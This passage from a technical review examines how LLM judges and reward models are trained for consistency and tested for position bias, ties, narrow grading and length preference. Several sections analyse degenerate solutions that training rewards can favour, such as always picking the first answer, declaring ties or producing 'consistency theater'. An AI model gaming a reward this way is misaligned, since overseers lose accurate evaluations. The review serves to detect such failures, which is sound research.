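| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.4 and 58.2 | 43.9 | 27.3 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the stricter reward. The share of pairs on which the judge was right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share on which it was right in neither rose by 5.8. Its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, so the judge had become more consistent without getting better at recognising the right answer.

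For the untrained judge, independence predicts a share of 54.7% × 54.1% = 29.6%, very close to the measured 30.2%. After training with the stricter reward, independence predicts 34.0%, well below the measured 43.9%, so training increased the correlation between the verdicts. The reward gives no credit for making the same mistake in both orders, but the judge uses the same parameters for all pairs. If it learns to ignore order on pairs it can judge correctly, it will probably also ignore order on pairs it can't.

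Some position bias remained. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the stricter reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%, but accuracy still differed between the orders by about 12 points. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 52.3% in one order and rose from 51.4% to 64.6% in the other, so the judge seems to have switched from favouring one position to favouring the other.

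In Whitehouse and colleagues' main comparison with other judges, the 8B scores match those of the model trained on both orders without the stricter reward. Their main results therefore support the rest of the method, such as the synthetic pairs and the written reasoning.

They also trained a grader that sees one answer at a time, so order cannot affect it. It earned a reward when the better answer of a pair got the higher grade, so a grader that gave every answer the same grade would have earned nothing. On PPE Correctness it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave equal grades on 9.4%, while the comparing judge scored 43.9%. If a coin toss settled the equal grades, the grader would be right on 58.5% of pairs, almost exactly the comparing judge's accuracy in a single order, so nearly all of the grader's advantage on this test comes from stability.

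### Comparing the two orders within one update

The stricter reward can't correct a judge that always picks the first answer. Such a judge is never right in both orders, so all its rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences between rewards to learn from.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, avoid this by rewarding each verdict separately and comparing rewards across the two orders. The judge produces 32 verdicts per pair, 16 in each order. A correct verdict earns 1 point, and the format of the reply adds or subtracts 0.5. The weight of each verdict in the update is:

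(R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its 16) / (standard deviation of its 16)

When the judge always picks the first answer, all 16 verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other. If format points are ignored, the second term contributes nothing because the rewards within each order are equal, but the first term gives every right verdict +1 and every wrong one −1. The judge therefore learns to pick the first answer less often when the second is better.

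If a length rule gives the wrong verdict all 32 times, neither term varies, so training on that pair does not correct the rule and other pairs would have to. Ordinary GRPO has the same limitation, because it needs at least an occasional right verdict to reinforce.

The labels come from checkable answers to mathematics and logical reading questions. Xu and colleagues paired correct with incorrect answers to build about 10,000 training examples, then trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on them. The table gives percentages on JudgeBench. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that every reply contains a verdict.

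| Training | Consistent | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 49.1 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 73.4 | 52.0 | 21.4 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7 | 51.7 | 26.0 | 62.9 |
| First term only | 69.4 | 49.1 | 20.3 | 64.4 |
| Both terms | 81.1 | 56.9 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

The full method improved most on what Xu and colleagues call accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, which rose by 7.7 points. Stable mistakes rose by 4.6 points, and accuracy in a single order rose by only 1.6. The pattern was similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs, where the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 37.7% to 45.0% and accuracy in a single order from 53.4% to 54.8%.

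This extra stability can still be useful. On JudgeBench, about 71% of the judge's consistent verdicts were right before training, and 70% were right after. A developer who discards contradictory verdicts could therefore keep the trained judge's verdicts on 81% of pairs, instead of 69% with the untrained judge, at almost the same reliability. But the developer would also keep more mistakes, because some pairs that used to get contradictory verdicts now get the same wrong verdict twice.

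The first term alone brought almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues explain this with the example of a judge that does well in one order and badly in the other. Suppose it gets 12 of 16 verdicts right in one order and 4 of 16 in the other. The first term gives every right verdict the same weight, +1. The second term gives +0.58 to right verdicts in the strong order and +1.73 to those in the weak order, which are rarer and need more reinforcement.

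The method also needed a large group of verdicts for each pair. With 16 or 24 verdicts instead of 32, the judge was right in both orders on about 41% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, and using 64 brought no improvement over 32.

### Paying for consistency separately

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, use the riskier sum of correctness and consistency. Their judge compares answers that may contain images and gives each a whole-number grade from 1 to 10. The labels come from preference data sets covering image generation, image editing and visual reasoning. The reward is:

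reward = format (0 to 0.2) + correct (0 or 1) + consistent (0 or 1)

With perfect formatting, a verdict that is both right and stable earns a reward of 2.2, and one that is only right or only stable earns 1.2. A judge whose original verdicts are always right but fail the swap test half the time therefore earns the same average reward as a judge whose verdicts are always stable but wrong half the time.

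Two rules limit degenerate solutions. The grades must differ, so the judge cannot always declare a tie. Training also skips any example on which all the original verdicts are wrong, so that enforcing consistency cannot reinforce a unanimous mistake.

To check consistency, the judge first describes the images, lists the claims in each answer and compares the claims with its descriptions. A program then swaps the two answers, along with all references to them in these notes, and the judge writes a new evaluation and new grades. The verdict counts as consistent if the judge still prefers the same answer. Since the notes carry over, the check tests whether the grades follow the notes, and it cannot detect a judge that describes the first image more favourably because it came first.

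Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 4,000 pairs, rose from 58.5% for the untrained model to 77.0% for the trained judge. But training also included imitation of written reasoning and a reward for correctness, and Kumar and colleagues report no benchmark score for a judge trained without the consistency reward. They do report that the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, despite balanced labels, until the consistency reward brought the two rates close to equal. This is evidence of less position bias, but they give no swap-test results for the trained judge on the benchmark.

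In a test on the untrained model, consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with a blank image and lowest with images from other examples. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency depends on looking at the images. But they acknowledge that a judge could learn "consistency theater", producing coherent notes that are unrelated to the images but still reverse correctly.

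A reward can also carry the name without comparing any outputs with each other. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, train a judge in three stages: imitation of example judgements, preference training against biases such as length, and GRPO with what they call a consistency reward. For comparisons and grades, this reward is:

- comparison: 2 if the verdict agrees with the stored scores of the two answers, otherwise 0
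- grade: max(0, 2 − |grade − stored score|)

Both parts of the reward compare the judge with stored references, so they belong to the task loss. If the references are good, a judge that matches them will also be consistent between grades and comparisons, but a constant judge will not earn the full reward. The grading part still gives a constant judge some credit. For example, if the stored scores are 6, 7 and 8 equally often, a grader that always gives 7 earns 1.33 out of 2 on average.

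Training raised agreement between grades and comparisons from 60.6% to 65.5%. Removing the GRPO stage lowered agreement with reference verdicts by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three test sets. Yang and colleagues do not report how removing it affected agreement between grades and comparisons, so that improvement could have come from any of the three training stages.

### Reward models and paraphrases

A reward model gives a single answer a numerical score, which developers use to choose among outputs or to train another model. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that small changes to the text often reversed which of two answers a reward model scored higher. To reduce this, they added a consistency penalty of the standard form:

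loss = mean of [(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²]

Here r(y) is the model's score for answer y, s is the score in the labelled training data, and y′ is a paraphrase written by a language model. They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained a second model with the penalty replaced by (r(y′) − s)², which treats each paraphrase as an extra example with the same label.

They then tested 28 kinds of alteration to the RewardBench benchmark, including typos, added quotation marks and changes to code. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model scored the better answer higher, before and after the alterations.

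| Category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original texts by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In three categories, a gain of 3.2 to 4.3 points on the altered texts outweighed this loss. On safety, the model became less accurate on both versions. The gap between them still shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points because accuracy fell further on the originals, so the gap alone would wrongly suggest an improvement.

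Wu and colleagues also report accuracy, because a robust model can be useless. They argue that accuracy on the altered texts measures quality better, because models can exploit quirks of RewardBench. In its mathematics questions, for example, the right solution always puts the result in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Part of the loss of accuracy on the original texts may therefore occur because the trained models rely less on such quirks, but this cannot explain the lower accuracy on altered safety questions. The training data contained no examples aimed specifically at safety.

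The benefits extended to alterations other than paraphrasing, and in two categories they came almost entirely from those. On difficult chat, the drop caused by paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop caused by other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. On reasoning, the drop caused by paraphrasing grew slightly. It is unclear why a penalty on paraphrase differences would help more with other alterations.

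Wu and colleagues varied the penalty weight α for only one alteration, which places the better answer before the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. The drop in accuracy shrank as α increased. But they do not report accuracy itself at each weight, and a model that gave every answer the same score would have no drop. The results therefore do not show at what weight the loss of information starts to outweigh the penalty's benefit, as it did in the linear grader.

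Using the reward models gives better evidence. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. In this and a related test, a second language model rated the penalised reward model's results better than the standard one's in up to 59% of comparisons. This second model had also written the training paraphrases, so a human check would be valuable. Still, a reward model that had lost most of its ability to tell good responses from bad would be unlikely to choose better ones.

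### Training on the judge's own verdicts

In all the methods so far, outside labels or stored scores limit how far a judge can drift. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, remove the human labels and train a judge on verdicts that it produces itself. Write −1 for a preference for answer 1 and +1 for a preference for answer 2. Each time a pair comes up, training proceeds as follows:

1. The judge writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict.
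2. The method averages the eight verdicts.
3. It adds the average of all earlier labels for this pair, starting with one from the untrained judge.
4. The sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the sum is zero, the pair produces no reward.
5. Each verdict earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not.
6. Among the matching verdicts, those whose critiques rank as most similar to the others earn an extra 0.1.

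A reply in the wrong format earns −5 instead. The judge also receives a weak penalty for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

This differs from majority voting because it also uses earlier labels. Suppose the untrained judge preferred answer 2, so the stored label is +1. The next time, five of the eight verdicts prefer answer 1 and three prefer answer 2. Their average is −0.25, and adding the stored +1 gives 0.75, so the label remains +1. The three minority verdicts earn a reward and the five majority verdicts lose one.

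Even if all eight verdicts preferred answer 1, the sum would be 0 and the pair would produce no reward. The label could become −1 only in a later round. The labels therefore behave almost like fixed targets taken from the untrained judge, and training lasts only four passes through the data. This makes rapid drift towards one verdict unlikely, but it also preserves many of the untrained judge's mistakes.

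The table shows average scores over five benchmarks, in percent, for judges based on two sizes of the model Qwen3.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| GRPO with labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| GRPO with majority votes | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Own verdicts with memory | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| The same, with the critique reward | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method beat training with human labels by about one point, but the label-trained judge had no critique reward, so this does not show that the judge's own labels are better than human ones. Without that reward, the method scored slightly higher than label training on the smaller model and slightly lower on the larger one. Memory improved on plain majority voting by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

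The critique reward may also have a degenerate solution. It compares critiques of the same pair and doesn't require critiques of different pairs to differ, so a judge could earn it with a stock phrase that fits any two answers. Liang and colleagues report that critiques became more concise, which could mean they became more focused or more formulaic.

The reward for verdicts does not rule out collapse either. A judge that always picked the first answer would earn the full reward on every pair if its stored labels all matched. The untrained judge's labels make this harder, since they presumably favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. But a pair's old label loses its influence if the judge contradicts it often enough, so the memory delays collapse but does not rule it out.

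The benchmark scores are indirect evidence that the judges did not collapse. On JudgeBench, where a verdict must be right in both orders, a judge that always picked the first answer would score zero. The two judges improved with training, from 50.0% to 56.1% and from 54.3% to 56.9%. The larger one also improved from 75.8% to 78.3% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can choose correctly despite differences in style, so it had probably not adopted a simple stylistic rule. These scores were measured after four passes, so they do not rule out collapse with longer training. In some models, majority-vote training on mathematics broke down only after a similar amount of training or more.

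None of the trained judges discussed here collapsed to a constant verdict. They all still distinguished better answers from worse ones, so the case for expecting a collapse rests on the form of the rewards and on what happened with majority votes in mathematics. A developer training a judge on its own verdicts could easily guard against it always picking the same slot by pooling the votes from both orders and counting them by answer instead of by position. A judge that always picked the first answer would then split its votes evenly and get no reward. This would not stop a judge from always picking the longer answer, which would still get the full reward.

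## Stable judges that are wrong and the tests that detect them

A consistent judge can fail in several ways, which different measures detect. Chance-corrected agreement reveals a judge that always gives the same verdict, swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias, and the spread of the grades reveals low discrimination. Only comparing the judge's verdicts with outside labels reveals an error it makes every time.

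### Why always passing looks accurate

Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, of which 95 deserve a pass and five deserve a fail. A grader that passes everything agrees with 95% of the labels and with itself 100% of the time. Two common measures give it no credit:

Cohen's κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Youden's J = share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1

Here p_o is the observed agreement with the labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the judge gave each verdict at its current rate but independently of the answers. For the grader that always passes, p_e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which equals p_o, so κ is 0. J is also 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

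| Grader | Accuracy | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 95% of answers at random | 90.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 85 of the 95 good answers, fails 4 of the 5 bad ones | 89% | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Accuracy ranks the only informative grader last, while kappa (κ) and J both rank it first. If half the answers were bad and this grader kept the same error rates, κ would rise to 0.69 and J would not change. A low κ can therefore result from a test set with few bad answers. J has a different weakness. With only five bad answers, changing the verdict on one of them moves J by 0.2.

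### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of these measures on real judges. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons labelled by experts' preferences), JudgeBench (labelled for correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer). For 17 of the judges, Norman et al. also repeated each comparison three to five times and swapped the answers. The table shows six of these 17 and gives test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance like κ but allows more than two runs.

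| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Swap failures, MT-Bench | Swap failures, JudgeBench | κ, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.283 |
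| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Of the 17 judges, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench and Minimax M2.7 the least, yet Minimax's κ on JudgeBench was more than twice Qwen's. High repeatability is easy to get in this set-up because Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0. At that setting, a model chooses its most probable output at each step, so its repeated verdicts mostly match, regardless of what they are based on. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

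Ties may inflate the position-bias figures. Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|, measured over both orders. Without ties, a pair that passes the swap test gives each slot one win, so only swap failures can move the probability away from 0.5, and position bias cannot exceed half the failure rate. For Qwen that limit is about 0.095, but the reported value is 0.192. Counting a tie as a win for neither slot could explain the gap, because a judge that often declares ties would then get a high value without favouring a position, and one that always declares a tie would get 0.5, the maximum. The swap failures are safer evidence, and they show that Qwen's verdicts often depended on the order.

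Swap failures do not reveal all of Qwen's mistakes, however. Qwen disagreed with the JudgeBench labels on 35.5% of pairs. If none of its verdicts were ties, each swap failure contained exactly one wrong verdict, and together these account for about 18 of the 35.5 points. The other 17 or so must come from pairs that Qwen got wrong in both orders.

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone uses a judge:

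1. Report κ or Krippendorff's α beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Present each pair in both orders and report position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, without reusing stored verdicts.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

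The fifth step detects Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini pass it with a κ of about 0.3 on JudgeBench. The fourth step detects Llama, which ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. This step is also the most demanding because it needs two labelled sets.

None of the steps tests for a preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length, found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that this bias no longer needs special attention under standard prompts. They acknowledge that they tried only one prompt template. The correlation is also hard to interpret alone, because if the better answers in a test set tend to be longer, even a perfect judge's verdicts will correlate with length.

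### What chance correction can and cannot explain

A second result from Norman and colleagues is weaker than it looks. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement exceeded its κ by 34 to 41 percentage points, a gap they call kappa deflation. They write that a judge with 85% agreement has a κ of about 0.48, and they put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible labels (first answer, second answer and tie). But chance agreement of one third would give a κ of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78. A κ of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71.

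The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people labelled a tie, while κ appears to include them. Suppose a third of the labels are ties, and the judge agrees with people on 26% of the ties and 85% of the other comparisons. Overall agreement is then 65%, and κ is 0.48. Most of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about which answers are equally good. The gap does not show that chance agreement inflates the 85% score by nearly 40 points.

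They also suggest that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. Chance agreement is one third for three equally common labels and 0.905 when two raters independently pass 95% of answers. On JudgeBench, with two labels and chance agreement of about 0.5, correcting for chance does explain most of the gap for weak judges. It reduces Llama's 66.4% to 0.33, close to the reported 0.283.

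Kappa can also fail to measure a judge's quality when a benchmark always puts the better answer in the same position. The standard RewardBench loader puts it first every time. The label is then always "first", so observed and chance agreement both equal the share of verdicts for the first slot, and every judge gets a κ of 0, however good it is. Raw accuracy can instead be too high, since a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

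### Grades that hardly vary

For graders, reliability is usually the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between answers:

reliability = between-answer variance / (between-answer variance + repeat variance)

The repeat variance measures how much the grade of one unchanged answer varies from run to run. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed grades, so the difference between two repeats has twice the repeat variance.

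| Grader | Between-answer variance | Repeat variance | Reliability | Repeats within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 52% |
| Narrow range | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.8 | nearly 100% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined | 100% |

Counting how often repeated grades fall within one point of each other makes the narrow grader look far better, although it separates answers no more clearly relative to its own noise. Both graders have the same reliability, because multiplying all grades by a constant does not change it. For the same reason, reliability does not show how narrow the range is. If the narrow grader's average is 7, about 97% of its grades round to 7. A developer therefore needs to know the spread of the grades as well as their reliability.

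A grader's reliability limits how high its validity can be but doesn't guarantee any validity. A grader with a reliability of 0.8 can have a correlation of at most √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with the true scores, but the correlation could also be zero.

Bunched grades are common. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges grade a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, seeing one answer at a time. The preferred answers nearly always got high grades, but two of the most repeatable judges also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

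The next table shows how often each judge's grades on the 1-to-5 scale matched preferences recorded from GPT-4. Girrbach and colleagues give agreement with and without ties, and the other columns follow from those figures.

| Judge | Preferred answer higher | Equal grades | Rejected answer higher | Right if a coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
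| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 61.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| Constant grader | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If ties count as correct, InternLM2.5 scores 85.9% and the constant grader scores 100%, ahead of every real judge. If ties are broken at random, InternLM2.5 is hardly better than guessing. Repeatability does not reveal these differences in accuracy. Selene 70B and Qwen2.5 70B were the most stable judges, each giving its most common grade 70–80% of the time over ten runs, but Selene was right about ten percentage points more often.

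A finer scale helps only if the judge can distinguish between answers that the coarser scale grades the same. On the 1-to-10 scale, Llama's ties fell to 27%, and its accuracy with ties settled by coin flip rose to about 75%. InternLM2.5's ties fell by half, but its accuracy stayed at 51%. Like TrustJudge, Girrbach and colleagues computed expected grades from the judge's output probabilities. This and a related method raised average accuracy by up to five points. Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4's preferences, which people may not share. Some of the ties may be fair, since a rejected answer can be nearly as good as the preferred one.

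### Stable under rewording but unreliable

Low discrimination can also occur together with stability across prompts. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured the two separately with a method from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, each graded text has an unknown quality θ, and the judge gives it at least grade k with probability:

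1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k sets how good a text must be to get grade k, and α sets how sharply the grades respond to quality. Seven judges worked with four versions of each prompt, which were the original and copies with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but θ is the same for all four. From the fitted model, Choi and colleagues calculate two quantities:

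- Prompt variation: take the variance of θ among texts with the same grade, average it over the grades for each prompt version, and divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. Values up to 0.10 are acceptable.
- Reliability: the variance of the estimated qualities, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty about θ. Values from 0.7 upwards are acceptable.

| Judge and task | Prompt variation | Reliability |
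|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether a summary's facts match the article | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, same task | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether a generated image matches its instructions | 1.32 | 0.94 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades for summaries hardly depended on the wording of the prompt, but they left so much uncertainty that only 55% of the variance reflected differences in quality, a reliability of 0.55. A likely reason is that most summaries got the same grade, which would leave little information to separate them. Three other judges also had reliabilities below 0.7 on this task. On images, Gemini's reliability was high, but its grades depended strongly on the wording.

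GPT-4o's reliability also rose, from 0.57 to 0.95, when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue with a five-point one. The method cannot score a grader that always gives the same grade, because there are no thresholds to estimate and the formula for prompt variation divides by the number of different grades minus one, which is zero.

A judge whose grades follow length would do well on both measures. The model infers θ from the judge's own grades, so for such a judge θ would be an estimate of length. Choi and colleagues therefore add a comparison with human ratings. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the judge's values to turn their distribution into the human one.

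This distance ignores which text has which value. If people's ratings imply qualities of −1, 0 and 1 for three texts and the judge's imply 1, 0 and −1, the distance is zero, although the judge has reversed the ranking. Correlations across individual texts are more informative. Choi and colleagues report correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for language tasks and close to zero for images. They tested only small changes to the prompts, so the ratings of a judge that passes could still change if the prompts were completely rewritten.

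### Repeating an answer that people reject

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with people. GPT-2, an old and weak language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people graded each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge graded it three times using written criteria.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
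| Correlation with average human grade | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human grade | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was also further from the human grades. Its grades had a correlation with human grades of 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics. Repeating the grading would not have revealed this difference.

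The judges also agreed with each other more than with people, at a correlation of 0.531. If human grades were all their grades had in common, the expected correlation would be 0.275 × 0.340 ≈ 0.09, so most of their agreement must come from something else they share. It is probably not length, which had a correlation of 0.09 with Llama's grades and −0.11 with Qwen's. Someone who used the second judge to confirm the first would have mistaken this shared influence for evidence of quality.

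These results come from two small judges and one weak writer. Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature, and that setting may explain much of the high repeat rates. The human grades are an unusually reliable reference, with an average correlation of 0.967 between raters. But Tiwari does not compare the judges with a baseline that gives every answer the same grade, so it is unclear whether an average error of 18.6 points is any better than that.

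A judge often agrees with itself much more than people agree with each other. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) evaluated AI-generated stories for five African communities by marking passages and assigning them to categories. The judge's agreement with itself on categories averaged 0.875 over three runs, substantially higher than agreement between people.

The comparison with human markings used F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's passages that match a human one and the share of human passages that the judge finds. Under strict matching, where one extra word can prevent a match, F1 was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for AmaXhosa. Partial credit raised the scores only to 0.20 and 0.17. People also disagreed about these stories, so the low scores do not reflect the judge's errors alone. They still show that the judge's agreement with itself cannot be taken as agreement with the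 annotators.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Many developers treat agreement among repeated answers, or among several models, as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected for a course. For each question, a student sampled 50 answers from a model in the GPT-4.1 family. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the majority answer was right.

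| Model | Accuracy | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The larger model gave more consistent answers but was no more accurate. A system that accepted the model's answer whenever at least 80% of the samples gave the same one would have been wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong in every student's runs, even though the students had written their own prompts, so averaging over prompts would not have corrected those errors.

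Higher agreement still went with more correct majority answers in all twelve combinations of model, prompt type and benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step improved its accuracy, and with that prompt only 28% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

Ding also made an exploratory check with three Claude models. For the two smaller sizes, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A panel of judges from different developers may therefore share errors too, but the models in this experiment answered questions rather than judged answers. The students had not recorded which model versions they used. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with known versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than the smaller model at the same accuracy.

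*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies a task closer to judging. Each of ten models produced something with a given property and then evaluated whether its own output had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer it. The tests covered 491 concepts and produced 3,951 results. Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted these for chance with the same formula as κ, but took the chance level from each test's format.

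A model that approves everything would score 1 on yes-or-no tests where it should approve its own output and −1 on tests where it should reject it. Mistral Large partly fit this pattern, scoring 0.64 when evaluating its own valid examples of a concept but −0.44 on examples it had deliberately made invalid. Including both kinds of test keeps a model that approves everything from looking consistent.

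Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with errors on clinical cases, using model mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-consistency reproduced more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their benchmark scores. One possible explanation is that a model applies the same misconception when it writes an answer and when it evaluates it.

This is an association among ten models in one field, so it does not show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe. Among the thirteen judges tested with SAGE, the more consistent ones were more accurate. The direction of the relationship evidently depends on which models and errors a study includes, so a developer cannot assume either direction for a new judge.

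### A test procedure for a new judge

A developer can start testing a judge with pairs of answers that need no human preference labels. Swapping the answers or rewording them without changing their meaning should not change the verdict, but altering a key number or inserting "not" in a true statement should. For example, the developer could take 100 good answers and make a damaged copy of each, padding half of the copies to be longer than the original and shortening the other half. The judge then compares each original with its copy in both orders.

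| Judge | Passes the swap test | Prefers the original | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tie" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always the first answer | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Longer answer wins | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Better answer wins | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the judge that follows quality does well in both of the first two columns. The damaged copies need to vary in length, because if they were all shorter, the length rule would also score 100%. For a grader, the developer can compare the average drop in grade after damage with the average change after a harmless rewording. If damage lowers grades by 0.6 points and rewording moves them by 0.5, the grader barely distinguishes damage from rewording. Shrinking all the grades reduces both numbers by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

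These pairs require 200 judge calls for the example above, plus some time to write the changes and check a sample by hand. The check matters because an intended paraphrase may alter the meaning, and an intended error may be harmless. The pairs also cover only the kinds of damage the developer thought of. A judge might learn to spot clumsy edits, or it might detect wrong numbers much more reliably than weak arguments.

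The tie rate and the distribution of grades can be calculated from outputs the judge has already produced. The developer should check both on ordinary answers as well as on damaged ones. A high tie rate is suspicious only if the answers differ, and a spread of grades that is too narrow for one set of answers may be correct for another. Neither measure would reveal a preference for longer answers.

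Comparing the judge with simple rules is a more direct test. A program can apply "always pass", "always the first answer" and "the longer answer wins" to any test set in seconds, and human labels then show whether the judge is more accurate than these rules. To compare the judge with the length rule, the developer needs to label only the pairs on which the two disagree, because on the other pairs both are right or both are wrong.

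For example, suppose the judge and the length rule disagree on 350 of 1,000 unlabelled pairs. People label a random sample of 100 of these and agree with the judge on 71. The judge's estimated advantage in accuracy is 0.35 × (0.71 − 0.29), or about 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about six points. Labelling 200 pairs drawn at random from the whole set would give a margin of about eight points. However, labelling only the disagreements does not measure the judge's overall accuracy. A judge that beats the length rule may also still be following some other rule, such as a preference for lists or for one model's style, which the developer would need to test separately.

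A small random set of pairs with human labels is therefore still necessary. With 200 labelled pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, which is enough to detect a poor judge but not to rank two good ones. The developer should record how many pairs the judge gets right in both orders, wrong in both orders, and right in only one, because swap failures can fall while the number of pairs wrong in both orders rises, as in *J1* and *J4R*.

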